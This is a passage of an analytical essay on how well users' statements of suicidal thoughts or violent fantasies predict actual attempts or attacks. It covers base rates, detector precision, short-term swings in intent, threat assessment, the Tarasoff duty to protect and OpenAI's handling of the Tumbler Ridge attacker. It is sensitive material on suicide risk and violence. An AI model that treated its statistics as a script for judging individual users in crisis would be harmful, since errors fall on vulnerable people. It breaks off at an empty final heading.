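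Other data support this. Jollant and Leon found no significant association between current major depression and acting on suicidal thoughts. In *Prevalence of and Risk Factors for Lifetime Suicide Attempts*, based on an earlier American survey of 5,877 people, Kessler, Borges and Walters found that every significant risk factor was more strongly linked to having suicidal thoughts than to going on to a plan or an attempt. Borges, Angst and Nock (2008) followed people for ten years and found that mental disorders at the start mostly predicted whether suicidal thoughts would begin or persist.

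A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 1,000 people in a group of 10,000 are depressed, and that 300 of them have suicidal thoughts, as do 270 of the other 9,000. Suppose also that one in ten people with suicidal thoughts makes an attempt, whether depressed or not. Then 30 of the 1,000 depressed people and 27 of the 9,000 others make an attempt, so the depressed people's risk is ten times as high. Depression raises the risk here only by causing more people to have suicidal thoughts. Among the 570 people who have them, knowing who is depressed doesn't help predict who will make an attempt.

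For much the same reason, hopelessness poorly predicts which people with suicidal thoughts will attempt suicide. Most people who are seriously thinking about suicide already feel hopeless, so if a user says "I keep thinking about killing myself" and then "there's no hope," the second statement adds little information about the chance of an attempt.

The comparison may make depression look less important than it is. Someone who thinks about suicide without being depressed must have some other reason, such as heavy drinking or a violent home. If that reason also makes an attempt more likely, the people without depression are themselves at high risk, and depression will seem to make little difference. Treating depression is still worthwhile if it stops the thoughts, because that should also prevent the attempts that would have followed from them.

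A previous attempt is a much stronger predictor of acting on suicidal thoughts. In the French surveys, people who had made one had about 11 times the odds of acting on such thoughts, after Jollant and Leon adjusted for factors such as age and income. In the 17-country survey, people with a plan had 7.5 times the odds of an attempt. Drug and alcohol problems and impulse-control disorders had weaker links with acting on the thoughts, though in the richer countries these links were somewhat stronger than those for mood disorders.

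Dobin and Brent (2026), in *Which youth with suicidal ideation will go on*, reviewed 52 studies of young people in which researchers had recorded suicidal thoughts before measuring later behaviour, or had asked about the two in that order. The best predictors of an attempt were a plan or intent, and thoughts that were long-lasting, intrusive and hard to control. Past suicidal behaviour and self-injury without intent to die were also strong predictors. A close relationship with a parent, support from others and a sense of belonging at school were associated with lower risk.

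Some reviews have found less clear results. *Exploring risk and protective factors* covers many of the same topics for young people, and *Exploring risk and protective factors which distinguish suicidal and self-harm behaviours* lists fourteen studies that compared how severe people's suicidal thoughts were and whether they had plans. In nine of them, these features distinguished people who had attempted suicide from people who had only thought about it, but in the other five they did not.

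Many of these comparisons are also between people who have already attempted suicide and people who have not. If those who have survived an attempt are less afraid of death, they may have been less afraid beforehand, as Joiner's theory requires, or they may have lost the fear through the attempt itself. Only studies that measure fear before an attempt can distinguish between the two. According to *Transition to a first suicide attempt among young and middle aged* (2023), long-term studies have also focused on psychiatric disorders, mental abilities and personality, and few have looked at people's social circumstances beyond basic demographics. Debt, eviction or divorce could lead some people to act on suicidal thoughts, and most of this research would have missed it.

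### Objections to the framework

Some researchers doubt that suicidal thoughts and suicidal acts have different causes. Chan and colleagues found that the factors that distinguish people with suicidal thoughts from everyone else, such as being younger, single and on a low income, also distinguish people who have planned or attempted suicide from those who have only thought about it. They take this as a sign that thoughts, plans and attempts lie on a single continuum. The Dutch researchers reached a similar view after finding no significant difference between the predictors of first suicidal thoughts and those of first attempts.

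Neither result is decisive. Chan and colleagues counted a plan as action, but a plan is still a thought, so their comparison is weak evidence about attempts. Only 0.9% of the Dutch sample, roughly 40 people, made a first attempt during the three years, so the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. If thoughts and attempts lie on a continuum, an assistant would take growing distress as a sign that someone is getting closer to an attempt, but if acting has causes of its own, distress can grow for years without an attempt becoming more likely.

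A second objection is that people can move from thought to action very quickly. In the 17-country survey, about 60% of the people who went from suicidal thoughts to a first attempt did so within a year of the thoughts beginning. Kessler and colleagues found that about 90% of unplanned first attempts and 60% of planned ones came within that first year. *Prevalence, Onset, and Course of Suicidal Behavior Among Adolescents and Young Adults*, a German study, gives the chance of an attempt as 17.0% in the year the thoughts began and 25.8% by the fifth year after it, so two-thirds of those attempts came in the first year. Dobin and Brent note that some young adults go from thought to act in 12 hours or less.

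An average over everyone with suicidal thoughts therefore obscures a large difference between new thoughts and old ones. A user whose thoughts began last week belongs to a group that acts on them at a much higher rate than people who, like the widower, have had them for a year. The later rate could be lower even if time made no one safer, because the people most likely to act quickly have already done so and left the group. Many people do stop having the thoughts, though. Only 31.3% of the Dutch participants with suicidal thoughts still had them two years later.

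Quick attempts are hard to explain with theories in which the capability for suicide builds up slowly, but they don't refute those theories. Someone could have lost the fear of death through violence or illness years before the first suicidal thought, and so already have the capability when the thought came. Planning is also not always a separate stage. People who reported no plan made about 38% of the past-year attempts in the richer countries and 29% in the poorer ones.

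A more basic objection is that some people attempt suicide without having reported any suicidal thoughts. Dobin and Brent cite a study of US Army soldiers in which 67.5% of those who attempted suicide had denied having such thoughts at their last assessment. In the meta-analysis that Jollant and Leon cite, only 22% to 46% of people who died by suicide had reported suicidal thoughts. The French surveys may show the same pattern. If 7.7% of the people with suicidal thoughts made an attempt, that would be 0.36% of everyone surveyed, but about 0.5% reported an attempt. The figures are rounded, so this is a rough estimate, but perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the people who had attempted suicide that year said they had not thought about it.

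Some people who acted without having reported suicidal thoughts must have been hiding them, and for others the thoughts may have begun after the last assessment. Poor questions account for more of these cases. Researchers who ask a single question miss an estimated two-thirds of the adolescents whose passive ideation a longer set of questions would detect. Theories that suicidal thoughts precede action can therefore still hold, because the thoughts may have been present but unreported. This doesn't help an assistant, which can respond only to what people write.

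Advocates of the newer cognition-to-action framework argue that the theories take too narrow a view of what adolescents think. Most attention has gone to serious consideration of killing oneself. The interpersonal and three-step theories treat the wish to be dead as a stage on the way to it. In adolescents the two often occur together, and some evidence suggests that the combination is more dangerous than either alone. Mental images may matter as much as verbal thoughts. In a study of adolescents on a psychiatric unit, those who pictured suicide had more than twice the odds of having made an attempt, even after the researchers adjusted for verbal thoughts. Studies of Black adolescents suggest that a small group make attempts without having suicidal thoughts beforehand.

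The proposal is to study suicidal thoughts alongside ordinary thoughts about death and life, such as a fear of dying, the idea of death as an escape, or hope and curiosity about the future. Hope can even be directed toward dying, if a young person gives up every other goal and puts their energy into that one. The proposal is persuasive as a criticism, but it is still a list of hypotheses that nobody has tested together.

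Direct tests of the older theories have had mixed results. One study linked fearlessness about death to suicide attempts in adolescents, as Joiner would expect, but adolescents with suicidal thoughts also tend to be more anxious about death. In O'Connor's model, exposure to other people's suicidal behaviour helps turn thoughts into acts. *Exploring risk and protective factors* lists nine studies of exposure to suicide or self-harm, five of which found that it distinguished people who had attempted suicide from those who had only thought about it. The general idea that acting on suicidal thoughts requires more than wanting to die has better support than any specific account of what else is required.

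### What "most never act" justifies

A suicidal thought, with nothing else known, does not justify concluding that an attempt is coming. Jollant and Leon conclude that more than 80% of people with suicidal thoughts in the general population, and usually about 90%, do not attempt suicide. An assistant that replied to each of them as if an attempt were under way would be wrong most of the time, even if it counted any attempt within a year rather than only that evening.

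A person who writes about suicidal thoughts may still be in danger. In France, 7.7% of people with suicidal thoughts made an attempt in the same year, about 15 times the rate for adults in general. Haregu and colleagues call the risk of going from thoughts to an attempt "moderate to high", while Jollant and Leon stress that most people with such thoughts never make an attempt. Both are fair descriptions of much the same numbers.

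The rate also depends on the group being measured, and any user belongs to many groups at once. If the assistant knows only that a woman in a rich country has thought seriously about suicide this year, the best available estimate of her risk is about 15%. If she says she has no plan, the estimate falls to 8%, and if she says she has one, it rises to 33%. An earlier attempt would raise it further, but nobody has measured by how much for every combination of these factors. Her risk stays the same during the conversation while the assistant learns which figure to use, which it could not learn from the fact that most people never act.

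Even the 33% figure covers a whole year. The assistant cannot tell from it whether she will make an attempt tonight, which is much harder to predict. Some responses don't have to wait for that prediction. People who never make an attempt can still suffer from suicidal thoughts for years, and most of those in Ontario had not spoken to a professional about how they felt. The widower would deserve to be heard even if it were certain that he would never act.

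## How well words predict action in the next hours or days

A suicide plan raises the chance of an attempt within a year to about one in three, but the decision to call for an emergency response tonight depends on the chance of an attempt tonight, or at most this week. Researchers have rarely measured that. As of 2017, less than 1% of research on risk factors for suicide looked at periods of a week or less, according to *Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors* (Kleiman, Turner and colleagues).

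### What counts as imminent

Emergency rules often depend on whether a danger is "imminent", but there is no agreed definition of how soon that is. *Research with adolescents who engage in non-suicidal self-injury* gives the next 48 hours and the next seven days as examples of definitions in use. *Exploring the Objective Signs of Imminent Suicide Risk in Psychiatric In-patients* examined the records of 18 patients who died by suicide and counted anything staff noted in the last 14 days as a sign of imminent risk. *Signs of current suicidality in men* extends the "near term" to four weeks, partly because signs in the last minutes or hours are hard to study.

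Other definitions of imminent risk have no time limit. *Using Voice Biomarkers to Classify Suicide Risk in Adult Telehealth Callers*, an Australian study, counted callers as at imminent risk if they said yes to three questions, about thoughts of suicide, a plan and available means. Helpline staff consulted for *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People* had no firm consensus on what the term meant, though they typically took it to mean a plan with a specific time.

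British courts have held hospital trusts liable for failing to prevent the suicide of patients who posed a "real and immediate" risk to their own lives, but this legal standard also doesn't specify a number of hours. OpenAI's threshold for telling the police about a danger to others, "imminent and credible", doesn't specify one either.

A man who plans to end his life on an anniversary three weeks from now, and has the means at home, is at imminent risk by the Australian test and the four-week limit, but not by the 48-hour limit. Predictions also look more accurate over four weeks than over two days, because the predicted act has far more time to happen. For an assistant deciding whether to treat a message as an emergency, the relevant period is hours or days.

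### Risk factors and warning signs

In 2006, the psychologist M. David Rudd and colleagues distinguished warning signs from risk factors. A risk factor, such as an earlier attempt or a psychiatric disorder, makes someone more likely to attempt suicide over months or years. A warning sign suggests that a crisis is happening now. *Suicide in pediatrics* says that warning signs help identify people who may make an attempt within minutes, hours or days. The widower's bereavement is a risk factor that stays the same from night to night. Starting to give away his possessions would be a warning sign.

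The American Association of Suicidology promoted a list of ten warning signs under the mnemonic IS PATH WARM: suicidal ideation, substance use, purposelessness, anxiety, feeling trapped, hopelessness, withdrawal, anger, recklessness and mood changes. A student could easily show four or five of these on the evening she fails an exam. Rudd hoped the short list would replace the 3,200 or so signs found online, which he thought led people to intervene when they shouldn't. But the association's director, Lanny Berman, conceded to critics that the list's sensitivity and specificity were "not great", according to MDedge, a medical news site. The evidence linked the signs to a raised risk at some time in the next 12 months, which made them closer to risk factors than to warning signs, and Berman said there was no research on the next 24 or 48 hours.

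A better test compares the same person at different times, because a warning sign should appear shortly before an attempt and be absent on ordinary days. Bagge, Littlefield and colleagues used a controlled design in *A controlled examination of acute warning signs for suicide attempts*, which studied patients recently admitted to hospital after an attempt. They noted that nobody had yet published such a study of a broad set of signs. *Age-specific profiles of suicide warning signs among Korean suicide decedents, 2013–2020*, published in October 2026, still relies on the distinction between signs that appear shortly before an attempt and those also present on ordinary days.

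Some risk factors help predict suicide within days when the danger is already high. *Variations in Suicide Risk and Risk Factors After Hospitalization for Depression*, which used Finnish national records, found that severe depression, a current suicide attempt and several other factors each raised the risk of suicide two- to fivefold in the first few days after patients left hospital. Because the baseline risk was already high in those days, the absolute risk for patients with these factors was very high. An assistant may therefore learn more about a user's risk this week from a mention that they left hospital a few days ago than from a long description of despair.

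### How quickly suicidal thoughts rise and fall

Suicidal thoughts can change so fast that an accurate assessment soon goes out of date. Kleiman and Turner's team tracked these changes in 54 adults who had attempted suicide in the past year and 36 psychiatric inpatients. Several times a day, the team sent questions to their phones about how strongly they wanted and intended to kill themselves and how well they could resist the urge. In both groups, more than a quarter of the ratings differed from the previous one, taken a few hours earlier, by at least a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. Hopelessness, loneliness and the feeling of being a burden rose and fell along with the suicidal thoughts, but were little help in predicting how the thoughts would change over the next few hours.

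*Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking* (Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues) followed 105 adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts. Over 42 days, participants answered surveys spread through the day and bursts of surveys ten minutes apart. Periods of elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. Using only the widely spaced surveys, the researchers estimated that a severe desire to die lasted 9.5 hours. With the ten-minute surveys, the estimate fell to 1.4 hours. Of the 31 people who reported a high intent to kill themselves, six did so only in the ten-minute surveys.

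Someone's current intent helped predict their later intent for only two or three hours, while current desire helped predict later desire for about 20 hours. An assistant that remembers that the widower wished to be dead last night therefore has useful information about tonight. But if a user truthfully said at noon that they had no intention of acting, that answer would no longer help predict their intent by late afternoon. Similarly, someone with strong intent at noon may have little by the time anyone reaches them.

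These studies show how suicidal thoughts rise and fall, but not which peaks lead to an attempt. *Don't Miss the Moment* (Kivelä, van der Does and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 23 studies that used repeated questioning and still described the short-term predictors of suicide risk as largely unknown.

### The time between decision and attempt

*The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues, 2009) reports on interviews with 82 patients at an Austrian hospital, held within three days of a suicide attempt. Nearly half (47.6%) said that ten minutes or less had passed between the first thought of suicide in that episode and the attempt. For 74.4%, the time from the decision to the attempt was ten minutes or less. Two-thirds had attempted suicide before, so for many of them the idea was not new.

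Studies elsewhere also found short intervals, though not always this short. Harvard's Means Matter page *When?* cites a study of people who nearly died in a suicide attempt. Of these, 24% said they attempted less than five minutes after deciding to, and another 47% said an hour or less. Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues found a median of 30 minutes for the whole process among Indian patients, about a quarter of whom took more than two hours (*Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*). ScienceAlert describes a study in which most answers were either under five minutes or over three hours, so an average would describe almost nobody.

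All these figures depend on survivors' memories, and survivors may understate how long they had been thinking about suicide. People who die may also think about it for longer before acting. In the Austrian study, patients who had thought about suicide for more than ten minutes had clearly stronger intent than those who acted faster. The woman who has decided to act tonight and worked out how belongs with the slower group, which is more determined but gives other people more time to respond.

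*Suicide prediction, prevention, and the blame culture* (Beezhold, Porter and colleagues, 2025) concludes that most people who die by suicide have not yet decided to do it when a clinician assesses them, so the clinician cannot discover the decision. A user, however, can write to an assistant during those ten minutes. The Austrian patients were mostly alone when they decided, but 63 of the 82 had been in contact with someone between the first thought and the attempt, usually by phone. Of those 63, 16 said that they wanted to die and 25 felt they had at least hinted at it. The study would not have included anyone whom such a conversation stopped from making an attempt.

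### People who deny suicidal thoughts and then die

In one group of patients who died by suicide within 30 days of a clinical assessment, 67% had denied having suicidal thoughts. Half of those who denied them died within two days of the assessment.

Some people who denied having suicidal thoughts must have been hiding them, but people whose thoughts come and go within hours can truthfully say they have none and be suicidal the next day. Better questions would not identify these people, but a clinician could agree with them in advance on what to do if the thoughts return.

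A "no" is therefore weak reassurance, especially about the next day. But it isn't a sign of danger, because the 67% figure is based only on people who died.

### What the prediction studies found

The best-known summary of research on predicting suicide, a 2017 meta-analysis by Franklin and colleagues, pooled 365 studies that followed people over time. According to *Suicide risk assessment*, a 2026 review, the meta-analysis found that prediction of suicide attempts and deaths had not improved in 50 years, and that any single risk factor predicted them only slightly better than chance. The review objects that no therapist would judge a patient on one or two factors, because in practice therapists form an impression from many.

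Expressing suicidal thoughts is one such factor. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies covering 4.7 million people, 5,811 of whom died by suicide. Jollant and Leon took their figures for suicidal thoughts and later death from this meta-analysis. Expressed suicidal thoughts were present in 41% of the people who later died by suicide (sensitivity) and absent in 86% of those who did not (specificity). Over an average of nine years, 1.7% of the people who had expressed such thoughts died by suicide.

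The odds of suicide were 3.4 times as high for people who had expressed suicidal thoughts as for those who had not. They were 8.5 times as high for people with plans or threats, but only four studies measured plans or threats. The results varied so much between studies that these averages are rough. *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment* cites an earlier meta-analysis that found no statistically significant link between suicidal thoughts and suicide among patients with mood disorders, perhaps because so many of these patients have suicidal thoughts.

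*Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide*, published in December 2025, illustrates how common suicidal thoughts are in psychiatric care and how rare suicide is. Clinicians recorded suicidal thoughts in 474 of 1,000 referrals. Of the 3,045 people the service assessed over the same period, two died by suicide while in its care. If suicidal thoughts were equally common among all 3,045, and both people who died had them, about one in 720 people with suicidal thoughts died by suicide during that time.

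McHugh and colleagues warn that the studies in their meta-analysis recorded suicidal thoughts at the start of a follow-up that often lasted years. Someone who had none then could have developed them a week before dying. What people say may predict their actions in the next hour much better than their actions years later, but the meta-analysis could not test this.

#### Combining many factors

The objection about single factors doesn't apply to prediction models, which combine dozens or thousands of facts about each person. According to *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt*, most of the models that Belsher and colleagues reviewed in 2019 classified at least 80% of people correctly, but in most of them no more than 1% of the people flagged went on to die by suicide. That percentage is low because suicide is rare, like the disease in OpenAI's example.

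*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 newer studies, mostly based on health records. The machine learning models missed more than half of the people who later died by suicide. Spittal and colleagues judged them no better than the older questionnaires and too inaccurate to use for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

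Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) report more hopeful results in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a review of 167 models with a median C index of 0.82. Given one random person who later harmed themselves and one who did not, the typical model gives the first a higher score 82% of the time. Developers had tested only 14 of the models on new groups of people, but five of those performed well. *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* (2025) found a similar figure, 0.84, for suicide attempts.

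The two reviews disagree more about what a model is for than about the facts. A model can rank people reasonably well by risk even when most of those at the top will never act, and a hospital might find that ranking useful for filling 50 places in a treatment programme. An assistant deciding whether to treat one person as an emergency needs to know how likely that person is to act, and someone ranked near the top by a model with a good C index may still be unlikely to act.

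#### Predicting from text

Most of these models use diagnoses and hospital visits, which an assistant does not have. *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* (Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues, 2025) used data much closer to what an assistant sees, 3,309 chats about suicide from Sahar, an Israeli crisis service. In 312 of them, volunteers and their supervisors had judged an attempt likely within hours or days and had called in the police or the online child protection bureau. The researchers counted phrases that expressed ideas such as loneliness, pain tolerance or a suicide plan, and trained a model to pick out those 312 chats.

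The model found 49% of the 312 chats, and 47% of the chats it flagged were among them. Language about a specific plan with intent was the strongest predictor. Language about depression, emotional pain and being a burden made a chat less likely to be one of the 312, which suggests that people in the most immediate danger may not be those who write most about their suffering.

That 47% is much higher than the predictive values in the other studies, but it measures how well the model predicted what the staff did. Nobody recorded whether the callers then attempted suicide. Volunteers are trained to act on a stated plan, so it is unsurprising that stated plans predicted their actions. A modern language model would probably interpret the chats better than a model that counts phrases, but training it on the same staff decisions would still not show whether it could predict suicide attempts.

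| Source | What the test predicts | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McHugh and colleagues, all settings | Suicide, over about nine years | 41% | 86% | 1.7% |
| McHugh and colleagues, outside psychiatry | Suicide, over several years | 22% | 96% | 0.3% |
| Spittal and colleagues | Suicide, mostly over 30 days to more than a year | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Spittal and colleagues | Self-harm treated in hospital, over similar periods | 46% | 95% | 17% |
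| Levi-Belz and colleagues | Staff calling in outside help during a chat | 49% | – | 47% |

The two rows from Spittal and colleagues use the studies that followed whole groups of patients. None of the rows gives the share of people who attempt suicide within days of writing a particular message, which is the figure an assistant would need.

### A worked example

An illustrative calculation shows how even a good detector would perform at the scale of ChatGPT. An estimated 1.2 million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose that one in 1,000 of them will attempt suicide that week. This rate is hypothetical, but the French figure of 7.7% a year would give a similar one, about 1.5 in 1,000 a week, if attempts were spread evenly over the year. Suppose also that a detector can identify the people who will attempt suicide with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity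 of 95%.

1. Of the 1.2 million, 1,200 will attempt suicide. The detector flags 960 of them and misses 240.
2. The other 1,198,800 will not. The detector wrongly flags 5% of them, which is 59,940 people.
3. It flags 60,900 people in all. Dividing 960 by 60,900 gives a positive predictive value of about 1.6%.

The positive likelihood ratio gives the same answer more quickly. It is the sensitivity divided by the share of people who will not act but are flagged anyway, which here is 80% divided by 5%, or 16. A flag multiplies the odds of an attempt by this ratio, raising them from 1:999 to 16:999, a probability of about 1.6%. The flag is informative, but the people flagged are still very unlikely to act because their initial risk was so low. The models that Spittal and colleagues reviewed had average ratios between 6.5 and 9.9, which would bring the predictive value here below 1%.

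The result changes a lot with the base rate and the specificity. In this table the sensitivity stays at 80%.

| Share who will attempt suicide this week | Specificity 95% | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 7.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 7.4% | 44% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 45% | 89% |

Greater sensitivity would help much less. In the original example, a detector that missed nobody but still had a specificity of 95% would have a predictive value of only 2%. Raising specificity is also harder than it looks in the table, because the usual way to do it is to flag only the most extreme cases, which means missing more of the people who will act.

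By asking questions, an assistant may be able to identify a group of users with a higher base rate of suicide attempts. Users who say they have a plan, the means and an intention to act tonight may attempt suicide more often, but nobody has measured how much more often.

Shortening the period has the opposite effect. If the attempts were spread evenly over the week, about one user in 7,000 would make an attempt on a given day, and 0.2% of the people flagged would act that day. Spittal and colleagues make the same point about patients leaving a psychiatric hospital. Of these patients, 6.5% harm themselves within a year, but 2.1% do so within four weeks. A test with a likelihood ratio of 20 would have a predictive value of 58% for the year and 30% for the four weeks.

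### What a weak predictor can justify

The low predictive value in the worked example, about 62 false alarms for each person correctly flagged, is a strong objection to sending the police to 60,900 homes but a weak one to asking the same people whether they are safe. A response is worthwhile if the good it does the one person outweighs the harm it does the other 62. A kind, direct question could easily pass that test, provided that it sometimes helps and seldom does harm. Deisenhammer and colleagues similarly conclude from their ten-minute intervals that it is better to ask a troubled person about suicide once too often than once too seldom.

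But if a response is easy and harmless enough to give to 62 people who don't need it, there may be little reason to use a detector to decide who gets it. Everyone who writes in distress could receive it, including the 240 people the detector missed. Spittal and colleagues argue similarly that every patient who comes to hospital after harming themselves should get a needs assessment, treatment for the causes that can be changed, and aftercare shown to work. In its guidance, NICE likewise tells clinicians not to use risk scales to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment.

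Seyedsalehi and colleagues counter that mental health services can't offer everything to everyone, so somebody has to choose. Without a model, that choice rests on a clinician's subjective judgement, which may be no more accurate and is harder to check. Their argument applies to scarce responses such as human review, but not to questions, which an assistant can ask any number of users. At ten minutes per conversation, reading the 60,900 flagged in the example would take about 250 full-time reviewers. If they took more than an hour or two to reach a conversation, the user's intent could already have changed completely.

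## Thoughts of harming others and reports to the police

If an assistant misjudges the widower, he suffers for it. If a user writes about killing someone else and the assistant misses a real threat, the person harmed is usually outside the conversation and knows nothing about it. Calling the police may protect that person even if it harms the user, but it is still uncertain whether the user will act.

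### How common violent fantasies are

Suppose a warehouse worker writes to an assistant, "I keep imagining killing my supervisor." Most people seem to have imagined something like this, though it sounds alarming. Kenrick and Sheets (1993), in *Homicidal Fantasies*, asked 760 American undergraduates whether they had ever fantasized about killing someone. More than seven in ten of the men and about six in ten of the women said they had. The men's fantasies tended to be more frequent, longer and more detailed. In *The Murderer Next Door* (2005), the psychologist David Buss reported higher figures, 91% of men and 84% of women, from more than 5,000 people in several countries.

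Neither sample represents the general population, and participants were asked whether they had ever had such a fantasy, so a few seconds of rage in traffic counts the same as months of brooding. Even so, a thought this common can't predict murder well. If two-thirds of people have had it, learning that the worker has too raises the estimated chance that he will kill someone by at most half, and by that much only if every killer had such fantasies first. Serious thoughts of suicide are rarer, so they can be much more informative. In the 17-country survey, people who had ever had them were almost 11 times as likely as adults in general to have attempted suicide.

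Persistent violent thoughts may be a better sign. Grisso, Davis and colleagues (2000), in *Violent Thoughts and Violent Behavior Following Hospitalization for Mental Disorder*, found that about a third of patients in American psychiatric hospitals had recently imagined hurting someone. Those who kept reporting such thoughts after discharge were more likely to be violent in the next 20 weeks. When the worker says "I keep imagining," the assistant has reason to ask how long this has gone on and whether the thought appeals to him or frightens him. If it frightens him, he may be like the father who is afraid to bathe his daughter.

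### Making a threat and posing a threat

Threat assessment means judging whether a particular person is moving towards an attack. The US Secret Service developed much of it in the 1990s to protect politicians, and schools and employers have since adopted it. Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil, who led the agency's research, examined 83 people who had attacked prominent Americans or come close to doing so. Fewer than one in ten had sent a direct threat to the target or the police beforehand. Fein and Vossekuil therefore distinguished making a threat (telling someone that you will do harm) from posing one (behaving in ways that lead towards harm). Some of the most dangerous people never make a threat, and many people who make threats don't pose one.

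Assessors therefore pay more attention to behaviour than to wording. Calhoun and Weston (2003), in *Contemporary Threat Management*, describe the usual path to a planned attack. A person has a grievance, then comes to think that violence would settle it. They research and plan the attack, prepare by getting a weapon, test how close they can get to the target, and attack. The worker has reached the second step, where most people stop. If he wrote that he had bought a gun and found out where his supervisor parks, he would be much further along, even if he never used the word "kill".

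Schools sort threats in a similar way. Cornell, Sheras and colleagues (2004) tested guidelines in Virginia, where school staff assessed 188 threats by students. The staff classed 70% as transient, meaning that the student had spoken in anger or as a joke and an explanation or apology settled the matter. A transient threat is much like venting. But the staff could talk to the student, the teacher and the friends who had been there, whereas a reviewer at an AI company usually has only the transcript.

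A threat can still be a serious sign. Warren, Mullen and colleagues (2008), in *Threats to Kill*, followed 613 Australians convicted of threatening to kill someone. Within ten years, 44% had another conviction for violence, and 3% had killed. These figures are a reason not to dismiss every threat as talk, but they would greatly overstate the danger from the warehouse worker, because these people had made threats serious enough for police and prosecutors to act on.

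### Leakage before attacks

Many attackers reveal their plans to someone. *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment* (Meloy and O'Toole, 2011) calls this leakage and defines it as telling a third party about an intention to harm a target. The FBI's guidance on school shooters also counts diary entries, stories and drawings as leakage. Vossekuil and colleagues (2002) studied 37 attacks at American schools. In 81% of them, at least one other person knew that the attacker was thinking about or planning an attack, but only 17% of the attackers had threatened their targets directly. Silver, Simons and Craun (2018) studied 63 active shooters for the FBI and found leakage in 56% of cases.

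These researchers started with attackers and looked back, so their figures give the share of attackers who leaked. The figures don't show how likely a user who writes about an attack is to carry one out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 people in a country commit a mass shooting in a year and that half of them wrote about it to an AI assistant beforehand. If 100,000 other users wrote similar things and did nothing, only about one in 5,000 of the users who wrote about an attack would have carried one out. The same base-rate problem makes predictions of suicide unreliable.

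Leakage is still one of the best opportunities to stop an attack. The Secret Service's *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021) examined 67 foiled plots against American schools. Most were discovered because the plotters had talked about them and someone reported it. If people who once confided in a classmate now confide in an AI assistant, the company that runs the assistant may be the only one able to make that report.

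### The therapist's duty to protect

American courts faced a version of this problem half a century ago. In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student in Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later.

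Her parents sued. In 1976, in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, the state's Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, this could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. California later narrowed the duty to cases in which the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Some other American states require therapists to act, while others only allow it.

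Justice Clark, who dissented, predicted that patients would stop confiding in therapists and that fewer would get treatment that might prevent violence. Griffin Edwards tested this in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) by comparing states before and after they adopted duty-to-warn laws. He estimated that a mandatory duty raised homicides by 5%. This is one estimate from comparing states that differ in many ways, but it shows that a duty to report could cause deaths as well as prevent them.

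The main argument for giving AI companies the same duty is that a company may be the only party that knows about a threat. When its staff read a conversation and judge how dangerous the user is, they do something close to what the psychologist did, whereas a telephone company never listens to calls. The main argument against is that the court based the duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient and on professional standards for judging danger, and an AI company has neither a patient nor an accepted standard. A broad duty could also encourage companies to review fewer conversations, since they can't report what they haven't seen. Limiting the duty to cases where a trained reviewer had concluded that a user was seriously dangerous would reduce that problem but still discourage companies from hiring reviewers.

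### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an education assistant before shooting herself. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports 27 injured, while Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports about 25.

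Sixteen days after the attack, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canadian ministers to explain how the company had dealt with the attacker (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had detected her ChatGPT account in June 2025, eight months before the attack. Reviewers then considered whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but did not tell the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". After police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, despite a system for detecting banned users who come back.

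Employees had disagreed about the decision. According to The Next Web, citing The Wall Street Journal, about a dozen of them reviewed the conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence. Some saw signs of an imminent risk of serious harm and recommended contacting the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided that the case did not meet a "higher threshold". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April 2026 for not alerting the police. The Next Web also noted that the conversations were not public, so outsiders could not judge how clear the danger was.

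The leaders may have been right that no attack was imminent. Eight months is far longer than any time limit that suicide researchers use, and nothing made public shows that she had a date in mind in June 2025. Poddar, too, waited two months. Imminence is a better test for suicide than for planned violence, because suicidal intent can rise and fall within hours, while someone planning violence may brood and prepare for a long time. A distant attack also leaves more time to prevent it, and police, doctors or teachers would have had most of a year to look into her situation.

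In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), Canada's Supreme Court held that a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable person or group can override the confidentiality between lawyer and client. The court said the danger must create a sense of urgency, but the act itself could be some time in the future.

Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the killings. The police might have found too little to act on and left, as the campus police did with Poddar. Outsiders don't know how many other accounts OpenAI banned around the same time for similar conversations, or how many of those users have hurt anyone. If there were thousands and only she attacked anyone, the employees who rightly wanted to report her might have been wrong about many others.

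### What OpenAI changed

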